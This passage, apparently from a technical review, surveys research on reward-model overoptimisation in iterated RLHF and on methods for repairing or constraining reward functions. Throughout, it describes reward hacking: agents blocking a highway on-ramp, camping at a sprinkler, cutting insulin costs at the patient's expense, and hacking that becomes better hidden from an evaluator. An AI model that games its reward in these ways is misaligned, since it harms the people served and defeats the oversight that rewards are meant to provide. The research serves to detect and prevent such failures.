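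*RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to reproducing iterated RLHF, reports that the developers of Claude and LLaMA-2 both showed that the method could significantly improve their models. It adds that outsiders lack full access to the data, models and training details behind those results.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, examines how the details of the loop affect the result. Their policy was a small language model with 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the raters. In each of four rounds, this model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps under a very weak KL penalty. They ran every configuration with eight random seeds, except one with four.

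The first experiment varied the comparisons used to fit the reward model: only the latest round's, those from all rounds pooled, or a sample from all rounds no larger than one round's data. All three options did much better than a single round. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, gold scores fell below zero for the first-round policies but stayed positive for the fourth-round policies. Pooling gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats, but training the reward model took more compute with every round.

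By the fourth round, pooling had also quadrupled the amount of data. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and one round here supplied only 1,000. Their threshold may not apply to this set-up, but part of the benefit of pooling could come from having enough data. A reward model fitted to 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers would have been a helpful control. The runs that used only the latest comparisons are more informative, because they had no more data than the first round and still avoided the collapse. Fresh comparisons therefore seem to help even when the total doesn't grow, although this was the configuration with only four seeds.

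Combining reward models from different rounds made less difference. Averaging their scores or their weights worked about as well as using the newest reward model alone. Larger reward models benefited more from being combined. By the fourth round, using either the average or the lowest score across rounds worked nearly as well as pooling the data when the reward models had 160 million parameters.

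The policy's starting point strongly affected the results. Wolf and colleagues began each round from the original policy, from the previous round's final policy, or from a point between the previous round's start and finish. Restarting from the original policy was the most robust option. When they continued from the previous round's final policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, while restarted policies with the same treatment of the comparisons improved every round. They attribute the failure to recover to a loss of variety in the policy's answers after long optimisation. Starting partway gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly still did not recover.

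These results suggest that a team should keep its original policy to restart from, even when it has a much better reward model, because the new reward model may be unable to repair a policy that has already gone wrong. But restarting discards whatever the policy gained in earlier rounds, so each round can improve it only as much as one stretch of training allows.

For most methods, the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth round under every design. Average scores can hide this, so Wolf and co-authors also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. After rescaling both to the same mean and variance, they calculated the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a statistic that is zero when two distributions match. In every round, the discrepancy rose again once the policy had moved far from its starting point.

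A low discrepancy is weaker evidence than a high one, because the statistic ignores which answer received which score. If the scores are distributed symmetrically, a proxy that ranks every answer in reverse order also has a discrepancy of zero. Reward models fitted only to the latest comparisons had a consistently low discrepancy in the final round, yet pooling produced better gold scores.

An appendix discusses whether the loop converges. A reward model is *performatively stable* if optimising a policy against it and refitting it to that policy's answers returns the same reward model. Repeated refitting converges on such a model if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally violates that condition, so the theory doesn't guarantee convergence.

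Even a stable reward model may be wrong, as when the analyst in the effort example keeps refitting her line to reports about $m$ alone. In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn of a similar outcome, in which the policy and its evaluator settle into reward hacking that is merely better hidden.

### Reusing the reward model on a new policy

When engineers restart the policy in each round, the reward model has to guide it through early behaviour that the latest policy no longer produces. Pooling old comparisons with new ones may help partly because the old ones cover that behaviour. A reward model fitted mainly to good behaviour might work well for the policy that produced the data and badly for one that has just started training.

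McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained one agent, which they call the *sampler*, alongside the reward model. They then froze the reward model, used it to train a new agent, the *relearner*, from scratch, and compared the two agents on the true reward.

One experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the sampler trained between batches of them, up to a total of 8 million steps. For each setting they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each reward model. Longer training made the samplers better and the relearners worse. The comparisons from a run of 8 million steps came overwhelmingly from good running, while those from a run of 1 million steps covered a wider range. McKinney and his co-authors suspect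 that the reward model overfitted to good behaviour and gave poor guidance to agents that couldn't yet run. They saw no significant effect of this kind in simpler environments with few states.

One of those simpler environments had a different problem. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms, and the samplers rarely left it. The comparisons therefore contained little information about the outer room, and individual reward models sometimes wrongly gave places there a high reward. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging barely affected the samplers, so someone who measured only their performance would have missed the benefit.

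McKinney and colleagues accept that a team can discard the reward model after training if it only needs a passable policy for the exact environment it trained in. They argue that such a method learns a policy, with the reward model as a training aid, and shouldn't count as learning what people want. This distinction matters to a team that plans to reuse the reward model with a larger policy or another training algorithm. The frozen Atari reward models of Ibarz and colleagues failed in this kind of reuse.

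*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports a more encouraging result. Newly initialised policies trained on the repaired rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose simulation, performance deteriorated when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair. The paper therefore recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as were used in the repair.

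This doesn't directly contradict the earlier failures, because the method starts with a hand-written reward and corrects it. The hand-written part may supply sensible values where there are no comparisons, whereas a reward model learned entirely from comparisons has no such default. The glucose result also suggests that a revised reward can be valid under limited optimisation but fail under more, even on a task where it has worked.

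### When retraining reinforces an error

In iterated RLHF, the policy has some influence over its own reward model because it produces the answers that people compare. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, model this as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting the policy's answers. Standard training treats the reward model as fixed and ignores how it responds to the policy.

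They derive the term that standard training leaves out. In a simplified version, where the reward model learns from numerical ratings, the term for an answer $y$ is

$$-\,(r(y)-U(y))\,\lVert\nabla r(y)\rVert^2.$$

Here $r(y)$ is the current score, $U(y)$ is the true value, and the squared gradient measures how strongly a refit on $y$ would change $y$'s own score. The term is negative for an overrated answer, so adding it to the reward discourages answers that score well now but would score lower after a refit.

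Nobody knows $U$ in practice, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose estimating the term from the reward model's last update. In the simplified version, the estimate is the change in an answer's score between the two most recent versions of the reward model. For instance, if an update has just lowered the score of proverbs, the policy receives an extra penalty for using them.

They argue that, without correction, the policy exploits the reward model's errors and the resulting data reinforce those errors. They tested this idea on an artificial task with ten dimensions and a single best action. The reward model was a small neural network fitted to a rolling store of 50 samples, each with its true value. Under standard iterated training, the policy at first moved towards the best action and then drifted away from it, even though the feedback was accurate. Drift was particularly likely when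 the reward model was too simple to represent the true values, and a larger reward model could improve standard training substantially.

That dependence on size fits Ackermann and colleagues' point that the best fit for a limited reward model depends on whose answers it has to score. Each refit may then make scores more accurate for some answers and less accurate for others, and a policy that keeps changing can exploit the less accurate scores. A larger reward model has less need to make this trade-off.

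Gauthier and colleagues also trained a language model with about a billion parameters for 500 iterations, with a frozen model of the same size serving as the judge. Another language model compared the resulting answers for 817 questions. The version that calculated the correction from the judge's actual preferences won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The version that used only the reward model's last update won 242, lost 201 and tied 374. If each tie counts as half a win, it won 52.5%, a small improvement.

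This experiment compared the corrected versions with ordinary retraining, but not with a frozen reward model, so it doesn't show that ordinary retraining was worse than no retraining. To save computation, the researchers also updated only the reward model's final layer. This limits what the reward model can represent, and a limit of this kind made drift likely in the artificial task.

Another difficulty is that a comparison records which answer was preferred but not why. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that when a model's biased answers were also its better ones, iterated RLHF could not remove the bias without lowering the quality of the answers.

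### Simulated judges, known answers and human raters

Human labels would have made the four-round experiment very expensive, because a single configuration needs up to 32,000 comparisons (eight seeds, four rounds and 1,000 comparisons per round). Ackermann and his co-authors justify using a gold model instead on the grounds that a small reward model imitating a powerful one resembles a large reward model imitating people. The gold model in this experiment was 100 times the size of the smallest reward models.

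Some of the differences between a gold model and human raters probably make retraining look better than it is. A gold model is a neural network, so another neural network may find it easier to imitate than human judgement. It also gives the same answer the same score every time, even when the choice between two answers is close. Human choices seem to become harder to predict as the answers improve. The final reward model of Bai and his co-authors predicted crowdworkers' choices correctly 74% of the time on the base data, 70% on the best-of-n data and 67% on answers from the iterated policies. With human raters, each comparison in later rounds may therefore yield less information than it does in simulation, and the plateau, which came after three rounds here, could come sooner or later.

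The simulated results about design probably transfer to human raters better than the number of rounds does. Pooling gives any reward model more data, and a policy that has lost most of its variety gives human raters as little to compare as it gives a gold model. But an experiment with a gold model cannot detect a policy that gets better at deceiving that model, because the experiment treats the gold model's score as the truth.

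Tasks with known answers avoid this problem. *Cooper* (2025) compares fixed and updated reward models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. With a fixed reward model, accuracy dropped from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1. With a reward model updated alongside the policy, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58.05%. The updates prevented the collapse but barely improved on the 58% that the policy had reached with the fixed reward model, so a team monitoring accuracy could have achieved almost the same result by stopping training before the drop. Rewards from simple rules also produced steady improvement on these problems.

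Human raters make errors that these substitutes don't. In the Atari experiments, human feedback usually worked about as well as labels computed from the game score. It did better in Beamrider but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The resulting reward models had what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. The annotators provided new comparisons throughout training, but these didn't remove the pits because the same preference shaped the new comparisons. A preference for a particular style did help in one of the 2017 robot tasks, where raters favoured clips of a four-legged robot standing upright and the agent learned faster than it did from synthetic labels.

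## Correcting a hand-written objective

Raters who teach a reward model from scratch have to convey everything through comparisons, even things a designer could have written in a line of code. Anyone who designs a reward for a driving agent knows that cars should keep moving, so using hundreds of comparisons to teach that would be wasteful. But a written reward is usually wrong somewhere. Designers traditionally find and fix the mistakes by training an agent, watching what it does, editing the reward and trying again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, suggests that this can work eventually but is slow and requires expertise in reinforcement learning that many designers lack.

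Keeping the written reward doesn't restrict what the final reward can be, because any true reward equals the written one plus some correction. Keeping it reduces the feedback needed only if the correction is simpler than the whole reward, for instance when the written reward is wrong in just a few situations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their repair method with a randomly initialised neural network, which contains no information about the task, in place of the written reward. The method failed to reach near-optimal performance even in a small gridworld, and they suggest learning a reward from scratch in such cases. A sensible check is to train an agent on the written reward and watch it. If the agent does part of the job properly, or fails in a way that somebody can identify, the reward is probably worth repairing.

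Engineers can repair a hand-written objective by adding a learned correction, changing the weights of its components, or searching for the reward that gives the best results on some other measure.

### Adding a learned correction

The simplest repair leaves the written reward $r_0$ alone and adds a correction $g$:

$$\hat r_{t+1}(s,a,s') = r_0(s,a,s') + g_t(s,a,s').$$

Here $s$ is the agent's situation, $a$ its action, $s'$ the situation that follows, and $t$ the number of rounds of feedback so far. The correction $g$ starts at zero. In each round, people compare pairs of *trajectories*, which are records of what the agent did over time. Engineers then fit $g$ to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model.

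Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, tested this design mainly on simulated robots, using a script with access to the true reward to make the comparisons. On eight tasks, with ten random seeds each, their agents did better than agents whose reward came from comparisons alone. In a button-pressing task, they started from a reward learned from demonstrations. Success stalled at 20% when they retrained that reward on comparisons, but reached 100% when they kept it fixed and added a correction. They attribute the difference to the abrupt change in training signal, which can degrade a neural network that has already learned something useful.

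To keep the two parts on a similar scale, they rescaled $r_0$ to have a standard deviation of one and limited the correction at each step to between −1 and 1. With this limit, no correction can reverse the order of two actions at a step if the written reward puts the worse one more than two points above the better one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found a more serious weakness when they tried this design on a gridworld where an agent has to water tomatoes. The hand-written objective also gives the agent reward for standing at a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered. The trained agent heads for the sprinkler, so every comparison is between two trips there. The raters prefer trips that pass more tomatoes, and the correction raises the reward for the few tomatoes along the route. The next agent therefore stays in the same area, which leads to more comparisons of trips in that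 area, and it never waters the tomatoes in the other half of the grid. The problem probably didn't appear in the robot tasks because their hand-written rewards already led the agent towards the goal.

*Preference-Based Reward Repair*, the method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose, changes which trajectories people compare. In each round:

1. Engineers train a policy on the current corrected reward.
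2. They sample trajectories from this policy and from a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few examples of human driving.
3. People compare each trajectory from the trained policy with each one from the reference policy.
4. Engineers refit the correction, starting from fresh weights, to all the comparisons collected so far.

The method also changes how engineers fit the correction. Let $D^+$ be the pairs that the written reward already ranks as the raters do, and $D^-$ the pairs that it ranks the other way. Write $g(\tau)$ for the total correction along a trajectory $\tau$, with later steps counting for less. The correction then minimises

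$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(r_0+g)+\frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\left[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\right]+\frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2.$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which is small when the corrected reward matches the raters' preferences. The second penalises any correction to a pair that the written reward ranks correctly. The third applies to pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly. It penalises fixing them by raising the preferred trajectory's reward rather than lowering the rejected one's, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too high for some bad behaviour. Both penalties weaken as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so enough evidence can override the written reward.

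An example with invented numbers shows why the direction of the fix matters. An agent chooses once among four actions, and the reference policy always chooses C.

| Action | Written reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C (reference) | 5 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 9 |

The agent trained on the written reward chooses A, and the rater prefers C. The refit lowers A's reward to, say, 4 and leaves C's at 5. D now has the highest reward, so the next agent chooses D, which is the best action. If the refit had raised C's reward to 11, the next agent would have chosen C, as the reference policy does, and earned a true reward of only 4.

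The method can also stop too early. Suppose B is really worth 12. The first round goes as before and the agent moves to D. The rater prefers D to C, and the written reward also ranks D above C, so the loss discourages any further correction. The agent stays at D and nobody sees B, because the written reward underrates it and the reference policy doesn't choose it.

### Four simulated tests of reward repair

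Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks that earlier researchers had used to study reward hacking.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | What the agent learns to do | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keep strict rules even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Save money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
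| Highway traffic | Pays for average speed | Block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Tomato watering | Pays for standing at the sprinkler | Stay at the sprinkler | 361 |

A program simulated the comparisons by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the true reward of each trajectory. The numbers of comparisons in the last column are large for a method meant to reduce the feedback needed, although many pairs share trajectories. The 6,241 pairs, for example, come from 79 trajectories of each policy. A rater would also have to judge most of these trajectories in full, and the traffic trajectories last 300 steps.

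The comparison methods included learning a reward from scratch and the residual reward models of Cao and colleagues, each with and without a penalty for straying from the reference policy. Another method kept the hand-written reward unchanged and applied only the penalty. The researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty for these methods, which gave them an advantage they wouldn't have in practice.

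In the main results, which used three random seeds, reward repair matched or beat every rival on all four tasks within the comparison budgets tested, and always produced a policy better than the reference. Three seeds are few for methods this variable, so the researchers ran six more for the rivals that also learn from comparisons, mostly over fewer rounds. With nine seeds, reward repair was significantly better than each of these rivals in at least one round on every task except traffic, where learning from scratch did about as well. No rival was significantly better than reward repair after the first round of feedback.

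Both changes to the method mattered. With the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss alone, the tomato agent learned to visit the tomatoes that the reference policy watered and ignored the rest. Adding the new loss to residual reward models without changing the comparisons was also not enough, except on traffic. The quality of the reference policy mattered less than one might expect, and a randomly initialised one worked nearly as well. Apparently the reference policy only has to behave differently enough to make the comparison informative.

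The true performance of some rival methods oscillated, falling after a new batch of comparisons and rising again after a later one. After about 1,800 comparisons in the tomato task, learning from scratch produced a reward for every step onto a tomato square. This reward fitted the data because the raters had always preferred trajectories that visited more tomatoes. But only the first visit waters a tomato, so a small error in the reward caused a large change in behaviour, and the new agent stayed on one square to collect the reward repeatedly. Oscillation is a practical problem even when a method eventually does well, because a team without the true reward can't easily tell which round's policy to keep.

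The repaired rewards also worked for new policies, except in insulin dosing when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair. Longer training gave equal or better results for traffic and pandemic rules, but worse results for insulin dosing. A plausible explanation is that it led to treatments that no comparison had covered. For those treatments, the correction would be little more than a guess, and the written reward's preference for cheap treatment could again determine the doses.

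### What the convergence theorem promises

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if two successive rounds of the version of the method they tested produce the same policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward.

The proof uses the earlier round, in which raters compared this policy's trajectories with those of the reference policy. The corrected reward agrees with their answers, and this policy is optimal for that reward. None of its trajectories can therefore rank below a reference trajectory under that reward, so the raters can't have preferred a reference trajectory.

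This argument depends on strong assumptions. Raters must make no mistakes, and they must judge each trajectory by its *regret*, which measures how much worse its actions were than the best ones available. They must also compare every trajectory that the two policies could produce, and training must find the best policy for each reward. The experiments met none of these conditions exactly. The simulated raters made random errors, judged by total reward, and saw only a sample of trajectories. In the tomato task, doubling the randomness in the comparisons clearly reduced performance. At the doubled level, raters would judge a pair correctly 75% of the time if they had previously judged it correctly 90% of the time.

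Even under its assumptions, the theorem guarantees only that the final policy will be no worse than the reference. It doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing or that the final policy will be good. In the example with four actions, an agent stuck at D satisfies the theorem but misses B. With a random reference policy the guarantee is nearly worthless, yet the experiments with random references went well, so the theorem can't explain much of the method's success. The decline in insulin dosing doesn't contradict the theorem, because longer training produces a different policy, which nobody has compared with the reference.

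The paper also gives bounds on the total loss during learning, but only for a variant that explores more actively than the version used in the four tasks. The bounds assume, among other conditions, that the true value of a trajectory is a weighted sum of known features.

### Adjusting the weights of several rewards

Many hand-written objectives are weighted sums, for example of a helpfulness score and a brevity score. Each component may be a reasonable proxy only up to some level. With fixed weights, the optimiser keeps increasing a component after it has stopped being a useful proxy, and the best weights depend on how long training lasts.

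In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by giving each component a target instead of a fixed weight. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One component measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. Their evaluation score averaged several other measures of text quality and diversity and included no human ratings.

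They first trained models on each of the two components separately. In each case the evaluation score rose and then fell, and they call the component's value at the peak its *proxy point*. The components are correlated, so optimizing one also changes the other. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from both sets of runs, which gave a pair of targets that differed from the two individual proxy points.

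Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, while requiring each component to equal its target. A *Lagrange multiplier* is a weight that the algorithm adjusts until such a requirement holds. If component $i$ has target $\theta_i$, current average $v_i$ and multiplier $\xi_i$, the update is

$$\xi_i \leftarrow \xi_i + \eta\,(\theta_i - v_i),$$

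where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target for intent is 0.50, the current score is 0.46, the multiplier is 0.30 and $\eta=2$. The new multiplier is $0.30+2\times0.04=0.38$, so intent counts for more in the next stage of training. If the score then rises to 0.53, the next update lowers the multiplier to 0.32. If it stays at 0.53 for six more updates, the multiplier reaches −0.04, and training starts to push the intent score down.

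A second version requires each component only to reach at least its target, so the component's multiplier can't go below zero. A component that has reached its target loses its weight, but training on the other component can still raise its score. The intent score overshot its target this way in the experiments, which may be why this version performed slightly worse than the first.

Both versions ended with better evaluation scores than ordinary training with fixed weights, averaged over five seeds. The method with equal targets also stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, so the method depends on knowing the proxy points fairly precisely. Moskovitz and colleagues gave the fixed-weight method the same number of preliminary runs to choose its weights, which makes the comparison fair. But they used the same evaluation score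 to find the targets and to judge the final models. The results show that multipliers can hold a model near a chosen point, but they are only weak evidence of whether people would prefer its replies. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implements the method with a single learned reward model and uses a gold model to find the proxy point, so the method still needs an outside measure.

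### Multipliers that settle down

The multiplier and the policy respond to each other, and they may never settle. A toy problem used by Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, shows why. In its simplest form, one number $x$ stands for the policy and another, $\lambda$, for the multiplier. The policy tries to increase $x\lambda$ and the multiplier tries to decrease it, so the standard updates with step size $\alpha$ are

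$$x \leftarrow x+\alpha\lambda, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda-\alpha x.$$

The solution is $x=\lambda=0$, but each simultaneous update of $x$ and $\lambda$ multiplies their distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. They circle the solution and slowly move away from it. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a starting distance of 1, the distance after 100 updates is about 1.64. Standard guarantees for such methods apply to the average over all updates, whereas a team normally deploys the last policy it trained.

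Li and colleagues add a prediction to each update. The algorithm first predicts the next policy using the previous multiplier, and the next multiplier using the previous policy. It then returns to the previous values and updates each one using the prediction of the other. In the toy problem, this makes the pair spiral inwards if the steps are small enough. They prove that the last policy converges to the best one that satisfies the constraints if the algorithm can freely adjust the probability of every answer. For a neural network, which can't do this, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on estimation errors and the network's limitations. The theorem concerns the rewards that the designer wrote down, so convergence doesn't correct a badly chosen target.

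Another 2026 method applies a multiplier directly to reward hacking. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct a reward from the differences between a model's answers before and after RLHF, then split it into interpretable features. They label a feature as hacking if it contributes unusually much to the reward on a set of known hacked answers. One of their remedies sets a ceiling $\epsilon$ on the total contribution $H$ of these features and updates the penalty as

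$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda+\alpha\,(H-\epsilon)\right).$$

The penalty grows while hacking exceeds the ceiling and shrinks otherwise. Beigi and colleagues say this keeps hacking below the ceiling at convergence, but the toy problem shows that standard updates of this kind may not converge. The ceiling also applies only to features that the known examples revealed, so an unfamiliar form of hacking would stay in the part of the reward that the method treats as clean.

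### Weights that respond to the rewards alone

If targets come from an evaluation score, someone has to supply that score. Some newer methods avoid this by setting weights from the component rewards themselves. They address a problem in training methods that generate a group of answers to each prompt and reward each answer by how far it exceeds the group's average.

Suppose four answers have formatting scores of 0.98, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98, and only the last one is correct. Rescaling each component to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one turns the formatting scores into −1, 1, 1 and −1, and the correctness scores into −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. With equal weights, the correct answer gets a total of 0.73, while two wrong answers get 0.42 because their formatting scores are 0.02 higher. A component that the model has almost mastered can therefore still have a large influence on what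 it learns.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of a component of the objective as the component's average score approaches its maximum. On mathematical reasoning, this improved correctness over an existing method in 12 of 15 comparisons. *SAW* (2026) sets the weights from the mean and standard deviation of each batch, and reports improvements in tool use and summarisation.

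These methods help a model divide its effort among several rewards, but they don't measure whether any of those rewards still tracks the true objective. In the conversation experiments, each component stopped being useful at its proxy point, which could be detected from an evaluation score but not from the component's own value. A weight that falls only near the maximum could let the model go well past that point. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) instead lowers a reward where value estimates or simulated annotators disagree, but this would miss any error they share.

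### Letting an outer measure choose the reward

Finding proxy points by hand takes several training runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find them during a single run. Their algorithm trains the model to a pair of targets, takes an evaluation score, and uses it to propose a better pair. The search method, Nelder–Mead, keeps three pairs of targets, which form a triangle, and moves the triangle towards higher scores. The algorithm performed well with much less total training than the methods that needed preliminary runs, although some searches ended at a local peak. Moskovitz and colleagues warn that the range of achievable targets was small, so the first triangle may already have contained a reasonable pair.

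This is a *nested design*. An inner loop trains the policy on a reward $R_w$ with adjustable settings $w$, and an outer loop chooses the settings that do best on a fixed outer measure $F$:

$$\max_w F(\pi_w), \qquad \text{where } \pi_w \text{ is the policy that training on } R_w \text{ produces.}$$

Singh, Lewis and Barto studied this question under the name *optimal rewards*. An optimal reward is chosen to make a particular learner do well on $F$, so it doesn't have to describe what people want. The inner reward is useful because $F$ may be slow or expensive to measure, or may give one score for a long task without showing which steps were good.

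The example with ten units of effort shows how much the result depends on $F$. Suppose the inner reward is $w\sqrt m+\sqrt{u}$, where $m$ is measured effort and $u=10-m$ is unmeasured effort. At $w=1$ this reward equals the true value of the work. For any positive $w$, the inner optimiser chooses $m=10w^2/(1+w^2)$.

| Weight $w$ | Chosen $m$ | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 8.00 | 4.24 |
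| 3 | 9.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 9.90 | 3.46 |

If the outer measure is the true value, the search settles at $w=1$. If the outer measure is $m$ alone, every increase in $w$ improves it, so the search raises $w$ without limit, $m$ approaches 10 and the true value falls towards 3.16. This happens even though the inner reward was perfect at the start and always included the unmeasured work, because the outer measure is the real proxy and the inner reward is a means of optimising it.

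*Meta-gradient methods* replace trial and error in the outer loop with calculus. They work out how a small change in $w$ would change the policy, and how that would change the outer measure. In this example,

$$\frac{dF}{dw}=\frac{dF}{dm}\times\frac{dm}{dw}, \qquad \frac{dm}{dw}=\frac{20w}{(1+w^2)^2}.$$

At $w=1$ the second factor is 5. If $F$ is the true value, the first factor is zero because $m=5$ is the best split, so $w$ doesn't change. If $F=m$, the first factor is 1 and the gradient is 5, which increases $w$. A real learner has no such formula for its final policy, so engineers usually differentiate through one or a few training steps. This speeds up the outer search but doesn't improve a bad outer measure.

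Language models can also write the rewards. Cao and colleagues asked GPT-5 for five candidate reward functions per task, kept the one that executed best, and froze it before learning a correction from comparisons. On simulated robot-arm tasks where the agent received the objects' positions directly, this gave better results than starting from hand-written or demonstration-based rewards. When the agent worked from images, the demonstration-based reward did best, and on walking tasks agents learned more slowly with GPT-5's reward than with the hand-written one. A team could make this a nested design by training a policy on each candidate, scoring the policies, and asking the model to revise the best reward. The team could read the final code to see what it rewards, but the scores would have determined which code was kept.

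Once an evaluation score guides the outer loop, the team needs a separate outcome measure to check the result. The team can also reduce the damage from a faulty score by restricting the settings. In the effort example, a limit of $w\le2$ would keep the true value at 4.24 or above even with $m$ as the outer measure. The small range of targets in the conversation experiments may have offered similar protection. Reward functions written as unrestricted code have no such limit, so the search has much more room to exploit a faulty outer measure.

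## Rewriting the scoring criteria during training

Language models can also write scoring criteria in ordinary sentences instead of code. A list of such criteria is a *rubric*. A second language model, the judge, checks an answer against each criterion, and the answer earns a share of the available points. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, define the score as

$$S=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k},$$

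where $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_k$ is positive for a merit and negative for a fault.

Rubrics are useful for medical advice, fiction and other tasks where no program can check the answer. Anyone can read them, and a team can change one criterion without refitting a model. But a fixed rubric gets less useful as the policy improves. Suppose four answers to a health question all meet three equally weighted criteria. Each scores 1, so the question provides no training signal for a method that compares each answer's score with the group average. If someone adds a fourth criterion that only two answers meet, the scores become 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.75, and the question provides a signal again.

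A rubric may also be incomplete from the start. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only whether the capital is correct gives this answer full marks.

Several recent methods let a language model add, drop or sharpen criteria while the policy trains. They differ in how much they leave unchanged. *RARE* (2026) replaces only *saturated* criteria, which no longer distinguish between answers. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise criteria but preserves what the initial rubric was meant to require. Dynalize (October 2026) keeps an ordinary reward model as the main reward and uses written criteria only to subtract points.

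### How Dynalize works

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, designed Dynalize for tasks where a reward model captures things that are hard to write down but also rewards bad habits. At training step $t$, an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ receives

$$R(x,y)-\lambda\,n_t(x,y).$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score, and $n_t$ is the number of current penalties that apply to the answer, according to the judge. Baldo and colleagues call the list of current penalties the *penalty buffer*. The experiments used $\lambda=0.5$, so each penalty that applied subtracted half a point from the score.

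The buffer changes as follows.

1. Every five steps, a large language model called the *proposer* receives 32 recent answers, two for each of 16 prompts, with their reward-model scores and the current penalties.
2. The proposer looks for flaws in answers that scored above their group's average, because training reinforces those answers. It describes each flaw in one or two sentences that a judge can check on a single answer.
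3. A candidate needs evidence from at least two prompts. A further check discards it if an existing penalty already covers the behaviour. At most one new penalty enters per round.
4. A smaller model, the judge, checks every new answer against all the penalties in a single pass.
5. A penalty leaves the buffer when none of the answers sampled at a step triggers it.

The proposer works in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for it.

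Suppose a reward model scores one counselling reply 2.1 and another 1.4. The first opens with filler and asks two questions at once, and the buffer contains a half-point penalty for each. Its reward falls to 1.1, so training now favours the second reply. In the Bradley–Terry model, though, half a point only offsets a feature that people choose about 62% of the time, so the penalty wouldn't fully cancel a stronger bias in the reward model.

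As in reward-model retraining, the correction can come too late. If all the answers to a prompt already open with the same filler, they all lose half a point and the differences between their scores stay the same.

### Results in counselling and fiction

Baldo and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on each task, with and without penalties. In the counselling task, the model wrote the next reply to a patient, and the reward model was based on clinical psychologists' preferences. The outcome measure was MindEval, a benchmark that scores simulated conversations from 1 to 6. In the fiction task, the reward model was based on readers' preferences between stories, and the outcome measure was EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which gives scores from 0 to 100.

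| Measure | Reward model only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling benchmark, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling benchmark, step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Counselling reward-model score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Fiction benchmark, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Fiction benchmark, step 200 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Fiction reward-model score, steps 150–200 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

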